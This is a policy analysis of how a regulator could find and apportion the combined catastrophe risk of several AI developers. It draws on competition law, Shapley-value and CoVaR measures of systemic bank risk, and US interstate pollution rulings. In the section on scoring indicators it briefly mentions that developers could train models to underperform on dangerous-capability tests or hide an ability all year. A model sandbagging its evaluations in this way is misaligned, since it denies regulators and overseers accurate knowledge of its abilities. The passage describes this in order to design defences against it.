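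This would suit AI safety in one respect, because developers know far more about their own models than a regulator does. If uncertainty counted against them, they would have a reason to share what they know. The regulator would also not have to prove some of what the Commission failed to prove in *Airtours*.

However, shares of risk can't simply replace market shares. A's share of the risk in the example, about 43%, would exceed the German 40% figure, and A and B together would have 79%. But these shares would be the same if all three risks were a hundred times smaller and nobody had reason to worry. A presumption for AI would therefore have to begin with an absolute limit, such as the 1% in the example.

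Market shares also do not identify a single group. If four companies each have a quarter of a market, any two or three of them together hold at least half. German authorities must examine the actual competition between the companies to decide which combination matters. The same problem arises with C, since A and B exceed the risk limit with or without it.

The grounds for rebuttal would also need to change. AI developers could easily show that they compete fiercely with one another, which helps rebut the presumption under German law, but fierce competition can lead them to cut corners on safety. If a developer could instead escape by showing that the total would exceed the limit without it, the rule might apply to nobody. Ten independent developers with a risk of 0.2% each produce a combined risk of about 1.98%. Removing any one of them would still leave 1.79%, so all ten could escape this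 way.

A finding that a group of companies is collectively dominant can lead to a duty for the whole industry, as happened with petrol stations in Germany. In 2011, the German competition authority concluded that five oil companies formed a dominant oligopoly in the sale of fuel to drivers. Parliament then required petrol stations generally, including those outside the five companies, to report every price change to a central database. Since 2013, drivers have been able to compare current prices on their phones. The database also makes it easier for oil companies to monitor one another, which is the first of the *Airtours* conditions, so the remedy can partly reinforce the oligopoly.

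### KPN and VodafoneZiggo

Article 102 mainly deals with abuses that companies have already committed. EU telecoms law is closer to safety regulation because national regulators can impose duties in advance on companies that have "significant market power", alone or jointly with others. The regulator must show that the companies have this power, but not that anyone has misused it.

The Dutch competition authority used this rule in September 2018 against KPN, the former state telephone company, and VodafoneZiggo, a cable company. Most Dutch households got their internet through one of the two networks. The authority concluded that the companies jointly held significant market power over access to fixed networks, and that without regulation they would have little reason to let other providers use their networks.

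It required both companies to open their networks on regulated terms, but in different ways. KPN had to keep letting competitors use its copper and fibre lines. VodafoneZiggo had to open its cable network, which it had not been required to do before. A competitor can rent the copper line to a single home, but many homes share the same cable, so VodafoneZiggo had to provide access as a service running over its network.

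Both companies appealed, and in March 2020 the Dutch Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal annulled the decision. It held that the authority had not adequately substantiated its finding of joint market power. As in *Airtours*, a high combined market share was not enough to establish such power.

The annulment freed both companies from their duties under the decision. This mattered most for KPN, which earlier decisions had regulated on its own. The authority had replaced its finding about KPN alone with one about both companies, so when the joint finding failed, no finding against KPN remained. The authority did not secure binding commitments on fibre access from KPN and its joint venture Glaspoort until 2022. An AI regulator could avoid this by adding any joint duties to each developer's individual ones, so that A would still have to meet its own safety standard if a court rejected the finding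 about the group.

### Apple and Google

The United Kingdom regulates the two large mobile platforms without having to prove that they form a group. Under a 2024 law, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity. The company must have substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in that activity. Its turnover must also exceed £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK.

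In October 2025, the CMA designated Apple and Google in separate decisions, each covering the company's own operating system, app distribution and browser. Virtually all UK smartphones use one of the two systems, and the CMA described the companies as an effective duopoly. But the CMA did not need to show that they followed a common policy or monitored each other. Users rarely switch between the systems, and most app makers need to be on both, so each company has power over its own platform whatever the other does.

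Designation allowed the CMA to impose requirements on each company, which it can adapt to that company's conduct, but did not by itself change how either company behaved. In February 2026, the CMA announced commitments that both companies had offered instead of formal requirements. Apple and Google promised to review and rank apps fairly and to take care with the data they collect from app makers. Apple also agreed to consider developers' requests for their apps to work with more of the iPhone's features. This mattered less for Google because Android is more open.

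Separate designations withstand legal challenge much better than the Dutch approach. If a court annulled Apple's designation, Google's would remain in force. But each company has to meet the legal test alone, as Apple and Google do. A, B and C fail it because each is below the 1% limit.

A legislature could solve this by dividing the 1% total among the developers it expects. If it expected three independent developers, each would get a limit of about 0.33%. A and B would then exceed their limits and C would not, and the regulator would not have to prove anything about the group. But a fourth developer could push the total over 1% again while staying within the same limit. The legislature would have to either lower everyone's limit each time a company entered the market or leave room for newcomers from the start.

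### Harm without coordination

Companies in a concentrated market can harm consumers even without following a common policy. Suppose two of four mobile networks merge. Before the merger, if one of them had raised its prices, some of its customers would have switched to the other. The merged company keeps those customers, so it can charge more. The other two networks then face less competitive pressure and may raise their prices too. Each company does what is best for itself, without needing to monitor or punish the others.

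Until 2004, EU law did not clearly cover such a merger if the new company was not dominant and the remaining companies were unlikely to coordinate, because the old test required the merger to create or strengthen a dominant position. The Court of First Instance's strict conditions in *Airtours* made this gap more visible. The new merger regulation instead prohibits any merger that would significantly impede effective competition, and treats dominance as only one way this can happen.

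The Court of Justice confirmed the broader reach of the new test in *CK Telecoms* (2023). The owner of the British mobile network Three had tried to buy its rival O2, which would have cut the number of British networks from four to three. The Commission blocked the deal in 2016, but the lower court annulled its decision and demanded proof that harm was strongly probable. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside. It held that the Commission need only show that harm is more likely than not, and rejected the lower court's narrow reading of when companies that act independently can harm competition.

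This is a better parallel for AI than collective dominance, because the risks of A, B and C add up even if each ignores the others. But merger law applies only when companies propose a deal, which the authority can then approve or block. It does not let the authority impose duties on an existing oligopoly. The nearest equivalent to a deal in AI would be the release of a new model. If A and B had already released theirs, the regulator could refuse C's because it would raise the total risk from 1.10% to 1.39%. That would put the whole burden on C, the newest and least risky of the three, while A and B could continue as before.

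Since 2002, UK authorities have been able to investigate a whole market and impose remedies if any feature of it harms competition, without showing that a company is dominant or has broken the law. The Competition and Markets Authority investigated high-street banking in this way and concluded in 2016 that the older and larger banks did not have to compete hard enough for customers. It ordered the nine largest providers of current accounts to build a common system, known as Open Banking, through which customers could share their account data with other companies. The nine banks had to pay for the body that developed the standards, while smaller banks could join if they wished.

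Germany adopted a similar power in 2023. After a market inquiry, its competition authority can order remedies for a significant and continuing disruption of competition. It can impose them on companies whose conduct and importance in the market contribute substantially to the disruption. Courts still have little experience applying this power.

These powers fit the problem of joint excess more closely than anything in Article 102. The authority assesses the whole market, identifies the companies that contribute most to the problem, and imposes duties on them without accusing them of wrongdoing. An AI regulator with such a power could find that the combined risk exceeded 1% and then decide whether to act against A, B or C. However, the authority in London needed a long investigation before it could act against the banks, and AI can change a lot in a year or two. An AI regulator would probably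 also need the power to order temporary measures.

### What an AI regulator could borrow

A direct test of the analogy is to apply the *Airtours* conditions to the three developers.

| Condition | Tour operators, in the Commission's view | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Each company can see what the others are doing | Large operators could follow one another's decisions about how many holidays to offer | Developers can't see most of one another's internal models and safeguards |
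| No company gains by departing from the common policy | If one offered more holidays, the others would too | A developer may gain customers by weakening its safeguards, whatever the others do |
| Competitors and customers can't undo the result | Small operators could not replace the missing holidays | A careful fourth developer would not reduce the risk from the other three, if the risks are independent |

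The three developers would fail at least the first two conditions and still produce a combined risk of 1.39%. Secrecy and rivalry count against a finding of collective dominance, but both can make AI more dangerous. A regulator that copied the doctrine would therefore miss some of the groups it most needed to find.

The doctrine fits better if developers tacitly settle on weak safeguards. The European Court of Justice accepted in *Impala* that companies can coordinate to lower quality or reduce innovation as well as to raise prices. If A, B and C could observe one another's published safeguards, and each chose not to improve its own because the others would match the improvement and remove its advantage, the *Airtours* conditions might be met. Article 102 could then apply directly. But competition law mainly protects customers and the competitive process, while the victims of an AI-assisted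 attack may never have used the product. Lawyers would also have to argue over whether weak safeguards make a model a worse product, since some customers prefer one that refuses fewer requests.

The test for membership of the group is therefore the part of the doctrine that transfers least well, but a regulator could still borrow the practice of stating a test in advance. Instead of links or a common policy, the test could require that the best estimate of the combined risk of a specified harm from all the developers' models exceed the limit. *Impala* suggests that the regulator should also have to explain how the risks combine, because without that explanation the total would mean as little as a market share on its own. The total is 1.39% if the risks are independent but only 0.6% if attackers can switch freely to the weakest model.

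Each developer should then be able to challenge the finding, as companies can under the German presumption. B could dispute the estimate of its own risk, or argue that its model only attracts attackers who would otherwise use A's. If B proved that its risk was 0.3% instead of 0.5%, the combined risk would still be about 1.2%. But if it proved that its risk was 0.1%, the total would fall just below 1%, and the regulator would have no case against A or C either.

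The regulator should also address its orders to each developer by name and make each responsible for its own compliance. A could not then excuse a failure by blaming B, and C would not be liable for A's. The Cewal judgment supports this approach for fines, and the British approach to Apple and Google applies it to duties governing future conduct.

Fair hearings would still be difficult, because the case against each developer depends partly on confidential information about the others. A could not properly contest a total of 1.39% without knowing how the regulator had arrived at B's 0.5%. Competition authorities routinely handle this problem by removing business secrets from the documents they disclose, or sometimes by showing the full versions only to a company's outside lawyers and economists. This might work for AI as well, but some of the evidence would describe how to defeat a model's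 safeguards, so the regulator would have to limit access to it more strictly than to commercial information such as prices.

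## Measuring each firm's share of a joint risk

If a regulator finds that A, B and C together exceed the 1% limit, each firm will want to know how much of the risk the regulator attributes to it. Bank regulators have faced this question since the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when tightly regulated banks got into trouble together. *The systemic importance of financial institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2009) explains that the question is hard because regulators need to calibrate their tools for the whole financial system but apply them to one institution at a time. Economists have proposed exact ways to divide the total, but regulators use cruder scores that they can calculate in practice.

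### Dangerous alone or as part of a herd

*The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues, 2009), known as the Geneva Report, blamed the global financial crisis partly on the assumption that a financial system is safe if each bank in it is safe. A bank that sells a risky asset may be acting prudently, but if many banks sell the same asset at once, its price collapses and all of them are worse off.

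The Geneva Report sorts financial institutions into four groups, according to how closely trouble at one goes together with trouble at others:

| Group | Example | Rules to protect the whole system | Supervision of the individual firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic alone | A bank too large or connected for any government to let it fail | Yes | Yes |
| Systemic as part of a herd | Hedge funds with large debts | Yes | Very limited |
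| Large but not systemic | Insurers and pension funds with little debt | No | Full |
| Very small | Small firms, especially those without debt | No | Minimal rules on conduct |

The report illustrates a herd with a number of banks that each hold an equal slice of the same portfolio. If one fails, the others probably will too, however small each is. A bank that lends only to one kind of borrower in one region takes more risk, but it endangers the system less because few other banks would suffer the same losses.

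Brunnermeier and colleagues disagreed about how to supervise the members of a herd. Some wanted regulators to keep controlling the risks each firm takes. Others saw no theoretical reason to interfere with a firm that isn't systemic itself, and would have set only simple limits on its debt and perhaps its growth. The second view is plausible for a small fund, whose failure mostly hurts its own investors. It is much weaker for developer A, because a catastrophe caused by A's model would hurt the public even if B and C did not exist.

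The herd is the closest of the four categories, because none of developers A, B and C exceeds the 1% limit alone. But a herd is dangerous because its members fail together, and these three jointly exceed the limit even if their risks are independent. They would strictly be a herd only if something linked their failures, such as the outside tool for detecting misuse in the earlier example.

### CoVaR

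The Geneva Report suggested measuring how one institution's trouble relates to trouble elsewhere with CoVaR, which Markus Brunnermeier had developed with Tobias Adrian. It builds on value at risk (VaR), the loss that a bank should exceed only rarely, for instance in the worst 1% of weeks. CoVaR is the value at risk of the whole financial system when a particular bank is in a particular condition. If that bank, i, is in distress, the definition is:

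Pr(system's loss ≤ CoVaRᵢ, given that bank i's loss = VaRᵢ) = 99%

The bank's contribution is the difference between its distress and an ordinary week:

ΔCoVaRᵢ = CoVaR with bank i in distress − CoVaR with bank i at its median loss

Suppose the system loses more than 4% of its value in the worst 1% of cases when bank i is having an ordinary week, and more than 10% when bank i is in distress. The bank's ΔCoVaR is then six percentage points.

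*CoVaR* (Adrian and Brunnermeier, 2008, revised 2014) estimated this from the weekly share prices of 1,823 financial companies between 1971 and 2013. Among leading US institutions, a company's own value at risk was only weakly linked to its ΔCoVaR, so a regulator who looked at each company in isolation would often worry about the wrong ones. Large companies with heavy debts and short-term funding tended to contribute more. A forecast using data up to the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the contributions measured during the crisis.

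CoVaR also deals well with companies that split up. If a large bank divides into ten identical smaller ones, each has the same ΔCoVaR in percentage terms as the original, because distress at one means distress at all ten. But the ten figures add up to ten times the original, so CoVaR can't divide a total among firms. A high ΔCoVaR also doesn't prove that a bank causes trouble elsewhere, because a recession might hurt the bank and the system at the same time. Adrian and Brunnermeier themselves advise regulators against using the measure as a target or as a basis for taxing banks.

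A lack of data makes CoVaR hard to apply to AI. A developer's share price mostly follows its expected profits, and there is no weekly record of catastrophe risk. Even with perfect data, CoVaR would miss the joint excess in the example, because it measures connections between firms, and risks can add up even when firms are unconnected. If the three risks are independent, trouble at A doesn't change the risk from B or C, so A's measured effect on them would be zero even though the total risk is 1.39%.

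### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a total exactly. Imagine that firms join a group one at a time, in random order, and note how much each one adds when it arrives. A firm's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all possible orders. Let v(S) be the risk of a group S, let Pᵢ be the firms that joined before firm i, and let n be the number of firms. Then:

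φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(Pᵢ and i) − v(Pᵢ)]

Three firms can join in six orders, so A's value is:

φ(A) = ⅙ × {2v(A) + [v(AB) − v(B)] + [v(AC) − v(C)] + 2[v(ABC) − v(BC)]}

The first and last terms each count twice because A comes first in two of the six orders and last in two others.

*Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2010) applied this method to banks. The values always add up to the total risk, and a bank that carries no risk gets zero. If two banks are more dangerous together than apart, they split the extra risk equally, which would also suit AI models that do more harm in combination. A regulator who is unsure which risk model is right can take a weighted average of the values from several. The table below shows this for A, B and C, in percentage points of yearly risk.

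| How risks combine | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.598 (43%) | 0.498 (36%) | 0.298 (21%) | 1.394 |
| Interchangeable models | 0.300 (50%) | 0.200 (33%) | 0.100 (17%) | 0.600 |
| Equal weight on both | 0.449 (45%) | 0.349 (35%) | 0.199 (20%) | 0.997 |

When the risks are independent, the Shapley shares are almost identical to proportional shares. When attackers can switch freely to the weakest model, the first 0.3 points of risk would exist even if only one of the three models were available, so all three firms split them. A and B split the next 0.2 points, and A alone bears the last 0.1.

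The bottom row shows that a regulator who gave equal weight to the two assumptions would estimate the total risk at just under 1% and would have no case against any firm. Yet the firms' shares would hardly change. In this example, uncertainty about how risks combine matters far more for deciding whether the firms jointly exceed the threshold than for dividing the risk among them.

A firm's share also differs from its power to reduce the total risk. If the models are interchangeable, C's share is a sixth, even though cuts by C alone would not reduce the total.

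Tarashev and colleagues tried the method on hypothetical banking systems with realistic chances of default. They measured each system's risk as its average loss in the worst 0.2% of cases. In one system, three large banks made up 40% of the total size and 25 small banks made up the rest. Each large bank was roughly five times as big as a small one but contributed about 18 times as much risk, because a large bank's failure is more likely to be part of an extreme loss. The researchers concluded that extra requirements should rise faster than a bank's size.

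This result does not automatically apply to AI developers. It depends on the size of the losses, while the example of A, B and C counts every catastrophe equally. The case for applying it would be stronger if a catastrophe caused by a large developer's model would also be worse, for instance because more hospitals or power companies used that model.

They also compared ways of setting capital requirements that would make the whole system equally safe. When banks differed only in their exposure to a common shock, equalizing their contributions to the system's risk required less total capital than making every bank equally safe on its own.

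### Which firm takes the group over the limit

A regulator might want to divide responsibility for exceeding the limit instead of the risk itself. The Shapley value can do this if v is 1 for any group above the limit and 0 for any other group. In each order, the firm whose arrival takes the group over the limit bears all the responsibility.

| Order of joining | Running total | Firm that crosses 1.0% | Firm that crosses 0.85% |
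|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.60%, 1.10%, 1.39% | B | B |
| A, C, B | 0.60%, 0.90%, 1.39% | B | C |
| B, A, C | 0.50%, 1.10%, 1.39% | A | A |
| B, C, A | 0.50%, 0.80%, 1.39% | A | A |
| C, A, B | 0.30%, 0.90%, 1.39% | B | A |
| C, B, A | 0.30%, 0.80%, 1.39% | A | A |

With a limit of 1.0%, only groups that contain both A and B exceed it. A and B each have a share of one half and C has none, although C supplies 21% of the summed risk. If the regulator lowers the limit to 0.85%, A and C also exceed it as a pair. A's share rises to two thirds and C's to one sixth, while the stricter limit cuts B's share from one half to one sixth. At 1.2%, only all three firms together exceed the limit, so each has a share of one third.

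Garratt, Webber and Willison (2012) applied this all-or-nothing version to banks in *Using Shapley's asymmetric power index to measure banks' contributions to systemic risk*. In their model, a crisis begins when failed banks hold more than a set fraction of the system's assets. They treated some orders of failure as more likely than others because a fall in domestic asset prices, for instance, tends to ruin the bank with the most domestic assets first. One reason they give for focusing on the bank that crosses this threshold is that its failure triggers the bailout.

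Garratt and colleagues' results were as unstable as those for A, B and C. In an example with three banks and a threshold of half the system's assets, the smallest bank had the largest share, 42%. It had plenty of capital and a mixture of assets, so it often survived the first failure and then caused the crisis by failing second. With a threshold of 20%, its share would have been zero. When they added a fourth bank and kept the threshold at half, the first bank's share rose from 38% to 79%.

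Because of this instability, a developer could be penalized when another developer reduces its risk. Suppose B cuts its risk from 0.5% to 0.4%. A and B together are then just under the 1.0% limit, but the three firms together still exceed it at 1.29%. C's share rises from zero to one third, even though C hasn't changed and the total risk has fallen. Developers would have good reason to dispute differences of a tenth of a percentage point in the risk estimates, which nobody can measure that precisely.

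Tarashev and colleagues found an even sharper reversal with a different measure, which counts only the losses each bank is expected to suffer in a system-wide crisis of a given size. In their example of five large and five small banks, at one level of correlation between the banks, the crisis consisted of two large banks failing, and the large banks had 100% of the responsibility. At a somewhat higher correlation, it consisted of four small banks failing, and the large banks' share fell to zero. Under the Shapley value of the total risk, the large banks' share changed only from 66% to 72%.

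Garratt and colleagues suggest an alternative in which a crisis can be partial. For the developers, v could rise steadily from 0 at a combined risk of 0.8% to 1 at 1.2%. A's share would then be about one half, B's three eighths and C's one eighth (13%). If B made the same cut to 0.4%, C's share would rise from 13% to 21%, instead of from 0% to 33%.

Proportional shares are even steadier. After B's cut, C's share would rise only from 21% to 23%. They are also easy to explain, and a developer can predict roughly how its own share would change if it improved. However, they don't measure the total risk, so the regulator must first establish that it exceeds the limit. The all-or-nothing calculation is a poor basis for setting duties, but it is still worth doing at that stage because it identifies which combinations of firms exceed the limit and therefore whose cuts could bring the total within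 it.

### Scores and surcharges for the largest banks

Bank regulators do not calculate Shapley values to decide how much capital the world's most important banks must hold. They use a formula from the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards. It has five equally weighted categories: a bank's size, its connections to other financial institutions, how hard its services would be to replace, its complexity and its activity across borders. Each category contains one or more indicators, such as total lending and other exposures for size. For every indicator, regulators divide the bank's figure by the total for a large sample of banks:

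Score = 10,000 × the weighted average of (the bank's figure ÷ the total for all banks in the sample)

A bank with 2% of every total would therefore score 200. Any bank that scores at least 130 must normally hold extra capital, money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The surcharge is a percentage of the bank's assets after an adjustment for how risky they are, and it rises in steps. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created in 2009, announces the results every November. Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026) gives the list of 25 November 2026:

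| Score | Surcharge | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | Seven, including Barclays, Goldman Sachs and UBS |
| 130–229 | 1.0% | Sixteen, including Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo |

Regulators try to keep the top step empty to discourage JPMorgan and others from growing into it. *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (Gandel, 2026) reports that the list has had the same 29 members since 2023. BNP Paribas moved up a step in 2026 and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down one. National authorities apply the surcharges, and the Federal Reserve sets its own for American banks.

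Outsiders can check the banks' scores. The FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) refers readers to thirteen published indicators for the banks in the sample, and the Basel Committee (2025) also released the totals that regulators divide these indicators by.

However, the system is slow. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB publishes 2025 G-SIB list* (2025) notes that the 2025 list used figures from the end of 2024. If the 2026 list followed the same pattern, BNP Paribas will have to meet its higher surcharge in January 2028 based on its accounts from the end of 2025. An AI developer could release several generations of models in those two years.

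The scores are also relative. If every bank in the sample doubled in size, the totals would double but no score would change, even though the system might be far more dangerous. A bank's score can also fall simply because its rivals grew. Scores for AI developers would have the same weakness as proportional shares.

### Possible indicators for AI developers

No regulator appears to score AI developers this way. The indicators below are suggestions based on how risks combine and what kinds of data already exist. Some go beyond the computation and revenue cut-offs in current AI laws.

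| Indicator | Risk it would reflect | Who holds the data | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users, and businesses that build on the model | Harm that grows with use | The developer and any company that resells access | Count accounts narrowly, or sell through resellers |
| Results on tests for dangerous abilities | Misuse and loss of control | The developer, government testers and outside evaluators | Submit a weaker version, or train the model to do badly on the tests |
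| How often testers get past the safeguards | Misuse | The developer and outside testers | Tighten the safeguards while the testers are at work |
| Computing power used to train and run models | Ability and scale, indirectly | The developer and its cloud providers | Spread the work across several providers or affiliates |
| Share of AI research that AI carries out | Rapid gains in ability that outpace safeguards | Almost only the developer | Redefine what counts as research |

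Size indicators alone could badly mislead a regulator. In the earlier examples, A, B and C had 100, 50 and 10 million users, and trained their models with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If users and training computation each counted for half of the score, A would have 65% of the total, B 29% and C 6%. But C contributes 21% of the summed risk, because it is comparatively careless with each user, which neither indicator reflects. Any useful score would need at least one indicator of how well a developer's safeguards work.

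Nobody has a reliable count of an open-weight model's users, because people can download the model and run it on their own computers. Its developer might therefore report fewer users and get a lower score, even if more people used the model. The regulator would have to estimate the number from downloads, or give open models a fixed score for this indicator.

Publishing the totals would also be riskier for AI developers than it is for banks. If the sample contained only developers A and B, A could subtract its own figure from the total and learn B's. If it also contained C, A would learn the sum for B and C. The regulator could restrict access to the totals, as competition authorities do with business secrets, but the scores would then be harder for the public to check.

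The Geneva Report dropped an initial proposal that regulators publish an annual list of systemic institutions, partly because firms might resort to "artificial behaviour" to get the status they wanted. The FSB does publish such a list. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed scoring banks on average figures over the year, because some were gaming the scores by shrinking their activities just before the end-of-year count.

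Averaging measurements over time would help with user numbers and computing power, which a developer could reduce for a few weeks to lower its measured share. It would help less with test results, because a developer could train a model to hide an ability all year. Outside testers would need to examine the version customers use, at times the developer could not predict. The regulator could publish the scoring formula but keep the test questions secret, so that developers could check the calculation without preparing for the test.

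## Identical or differentiated obligations

Once a regulator finds that A, B and C jointly exceed the limit, it must decide whether to impose the same duties on all three or vary them with each firm's risk, size or costs. Differentiated duties tend to be cheaper when the firms' risks add up, because firms that can still reduce risk easily can do more of the reduction. A common minimum matters more when attackers can switch between models. The regulator can combine a common minimum with differentiated duties, but it still has to keep checking the total risk.

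### What each rule would cost

The three risks add up to 1.4%, so the group has to cut 0.4 percentage points to reach the 1.0% limit. (The exact combined risk, 1.39%, would allow a slightly smaller cut.) Suppose each firm makes its easiest improvements first, so that further cuts become more expensive. Let the cost of cutting r tenths of a percentage point be r² for A, 2r² for B and 4r² for C. A cut of 0.1 points then costs A one unit, B two and C four, and a cut of 0.2 points costs each firm four times as much.

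The table shows each firm's cut in percentage points, with its cost in brackets.

| Rule | A | B | C | Total cost | Highest single risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A cuts | 0.40 (16.0) | 0 | 0 | 16.0 | 0.50% |
| Identical cuts | 0.13 (1.8) | 0.13 (3.6) | 0.13 (7.1) | 12.4 | 0.47% |
| Identical ceiling of 0.35% | 0.25 (6.3) | 0.15 (4.5) | 0 | 10.8 | 0.35% |
| Proportional cuts | 0.17 (2.9) | 0.14 (4.1) | 0.09 (2.9) | 10.0 | 0.43% |
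| Least-cost cuts | 0.23 (5.2) | 0.11 (2.6) | 0.06 (1.3) | 9.1 | 0.39% |

(Totals use unrounded figures.)

Identical cuts and an identical ceiling both treat the firms alike, but they burden different firms. With identical cuts, C pays four times as much as A for the same reduction. With the ceiling, A pays the most and C pays nothing, because C is already below 0.35%. A regulator that applies one rule to everyone therefore still has to decide who bears most of the cost.

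The cheapest division gives all three firms the same marginal cost, the cost of cutting a little more. Under identical cuts, the marginal cost per tenth of a point is about 2.7 for A and 10.7 for C, so the group would save money if A cut slightly more and C slightly less. Further shifts save money until the marginal cost is about 4.6 for every firm. A then makes 57% of the total cut, and no more because its last improvements would be very expensive.

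The ranking of the rules depends on A, the riskiest firm, also having the cheapest improvements. If A and C swapped costs, the least-cost division would still cost 9.1 and identical cuts 12.4, but proportional cuts would cost 16.6 and the ceiling 29.5. A regulator that knows nothing about the firms' costs therefore can't assume that proportional cuts are cheaper than identical ones.

### Pollution that crosses state lines

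American air-pollution law has dealt with almost the same problem. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much of certain pollutants the outdoor air may contain, but wind carries pollution from "upwind" states into "downwind" ones. A downwind state can therefore exceed the limit no matter how strictly it regulates its own factories.

Congress first tried to regulate each polluter separately. Justice Ginsburg (2014), in *Environmental Protection Agency v. EME Homer City Generation, L. P.*, explains that the 1977 version of the law's Good Neighbor Provision covered a source only if its emissions alone were enough to put another state over the limit. That version proved ineffective because regulators often couldn't identify any one source as the cause. A rule that applied the 1% limit to A, B and C one at a time would fail for the same reason. In 1990 Congress extended the provision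 to pollution that will "contribute significantly" to another state's excess, so a state could be responsible for part of a problem it hadn't caused alone.

The new wording didn't specify how to divide the work. The EPA's 2011 rule, which covered 27 upwind states, did so in two steps:

1. **Contribution screen.** The EPA exempted any state that contributed less than 1% of the relevant pollution limit to every downwind location it measured.
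2. **Cost threshold.** For the remaining states, it estimated how far emissions would fall if every source adopted all the controls available below a certain cost per ton. It modeled the effect on downwind air at several cost levels and chose levels at which air quality noticeably improved. For nitrogen oxides, this was $500 per ton. Each state then received an emissions budget equal to what it would still emit after adopting those controls.

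Applied to AI, the screen would exempt developers with a yearly risk below 0.01%, which is 1% of the limit. A, B and C all far exceed that. The second step would require each of them to adopt every safeguard that costs less than about 4.6 units per tenth of a point, which produces the least-cost cuts in the table. The cost threshold is the same for everyone, but the resulting duties differ, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category.

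### Why the Supreme Court rejected proportional cuts

The federal appeals court in Washington struck down the EPA's rule in 2012 because it thought each state should cut pollution in proportion to its contribution. *Unpacking EME Homer* (Farber, 2015) quotes an example from the judgment, in which the limit is 100 units and a downwind area has 150. The area produces 90 units itself, and three upwind states contribute 10, 20 and 30. The upwind states would have to eliminate 8⅓, 16⅔ and 25 units, or five sixths of what each sends.

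The Supreme Court reversed this decision by six votes to two. In Ginsburg's simplified example, the limit is 100 parts per billion, the downwind state has 130, and three upwind states contribute 30 each. The EPA may eliminate only 30 of those 90 parts, and the law doesn't specify which 30. The majority found it reasonable for the EPA to choose the 30 that were cheapest to eliminate.

It gave two reasons in favour of the EPA's approach. The same improvement would cost much less than under proportional cuts, and the approach was fair to states that had already invested in clean technology. Suppose a populous state with modern equipment and a smaller state with old, dirty plants cause equal harm downwind. Equal cuts would force the cleaner state to pay far more per ton, because it has already used the cheap controls, and would let the dirtier state benefit from its neighbour's efforts without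 matching them.

In the earlier example of harm that grows with the number of users, A and B were in the same position as those two states. Each caused 200 serious harms a year, but A had twice as many users and was twice as careful with each one. Proportional cuts would require the same of both, whereas a cost threshold would probably require more of B.

However, a cheap improvement isn't always evidence of past neglect. A developer might have low costs because its engineers are better. According to an industry brief that Farber cites, Florida had to make more than 15,000 of the 19,000 tons of summer nitrogen-oxide cuts required from states under the $500 threshold. Farber presumes that Florida had previously done little to control its emissions, which would make the result fair, but he doesn't show that this is why its share was so large.

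The majority also thought proportional cuts were unworkable because most states pollute several others. If state Y sends five times as much pollution as X to one downwind state, but X sends seven times as much as Y to another, each would apparently have to cut several times as much as the other. Farber points out that this is a mistake, because both can cut their emissions by the same percentage. If they each halve their emissions, their contributions to both downwind states also halve. The drawback is that the worst-affected downwind state determines the percentage. If it needs a 50% reduction, another state that needs only 25% also gets 50%.

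An AI regulator would face a milder version of this problem if it limited several kinds of harm. For example, the combined risk of cyberattacks might have to fall by 25% and the combined risk of biological attacks by 50%. A developer can often add safeguards against one without changing its safeguards against the other, so the regulator could set a separate percentage reduction for each. It couldn't do this if the only remedy were to delay the whole model.

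### Limits on over-control

The Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court that the EPA may not demand more than the problem requires. The agency can't make a state cut emissions beyond what every affected downwind state needs, or push a state's contribution below the 1% screen. Some excess is still acceptable, because a cut that one downwind state needs may make the air in another cleaner than required. Ginsburg also allowed for error, since wind and energy use change unpredictably and the EPA has an equal duty to avoid doing too little. A state that thinks the EPA has asked too much of it can challenge its own budget without overturning the whole rule.

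If an AI regulator set its cost threshold at 6 units instead of 4.6, the combined risk would fall to about 0.88%. C could then object that the group had cut risk by 0.12 percentage points more than necessary. The regulator would need some of the leeway that the Court gave the EPA, since nobody can measure AI risk to a tenth of a percentage point. But if that leeway were unlimited, the regulator could demand any cut and justify the excess as a precaution.

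The contribution screen measures risk directly, but like a revenue cut-off, it leaves out the combined risk of the firms it exempts. If it exempted 100 developers that each contributed 0.009% risk, it would leave out about 0.9 percentage points.

The evidence on whether cost-based division works is encouraging but limited. An earlier EPA programme required 22 states and Washington, D.C., to adopt controls that cost up to $2,000 per ton. Farber quotes figures showing that ground-level ozone fell by 10% between 2002 and 2007, and that emissions in the 2007 ozone season were 5% below the cap. These figures don't show whether proportional cuts would have worked as well.

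The Court also relied on *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. It abandoned that doctrine in June 2024 but left earlier decisions in place. National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules, Punts Questions of Broader Authority* (2026) describes the EPA as rewriting its power-plant rules without that deference. A legislature that wants an AI regulator to divide duties by cost should therefore say so in the law, since a court might not accept the regulator's own choice of method.

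### When a member leaves the group

A regulator may calculate duties for a whole group and then lose power over some members. This happened to the EPA after it tightened the ozone limit from 75 to 70 parts per billion in 2015. It later rejected many states' own plans for protecting neighbouring states, and in 2023 it issued a single federal plan for 23 states. Several courts suspended the rejections for 12 of the 23, which removed those states from the federal plan. They accounted for more than 70% of the emissions the EPA had meant to address.

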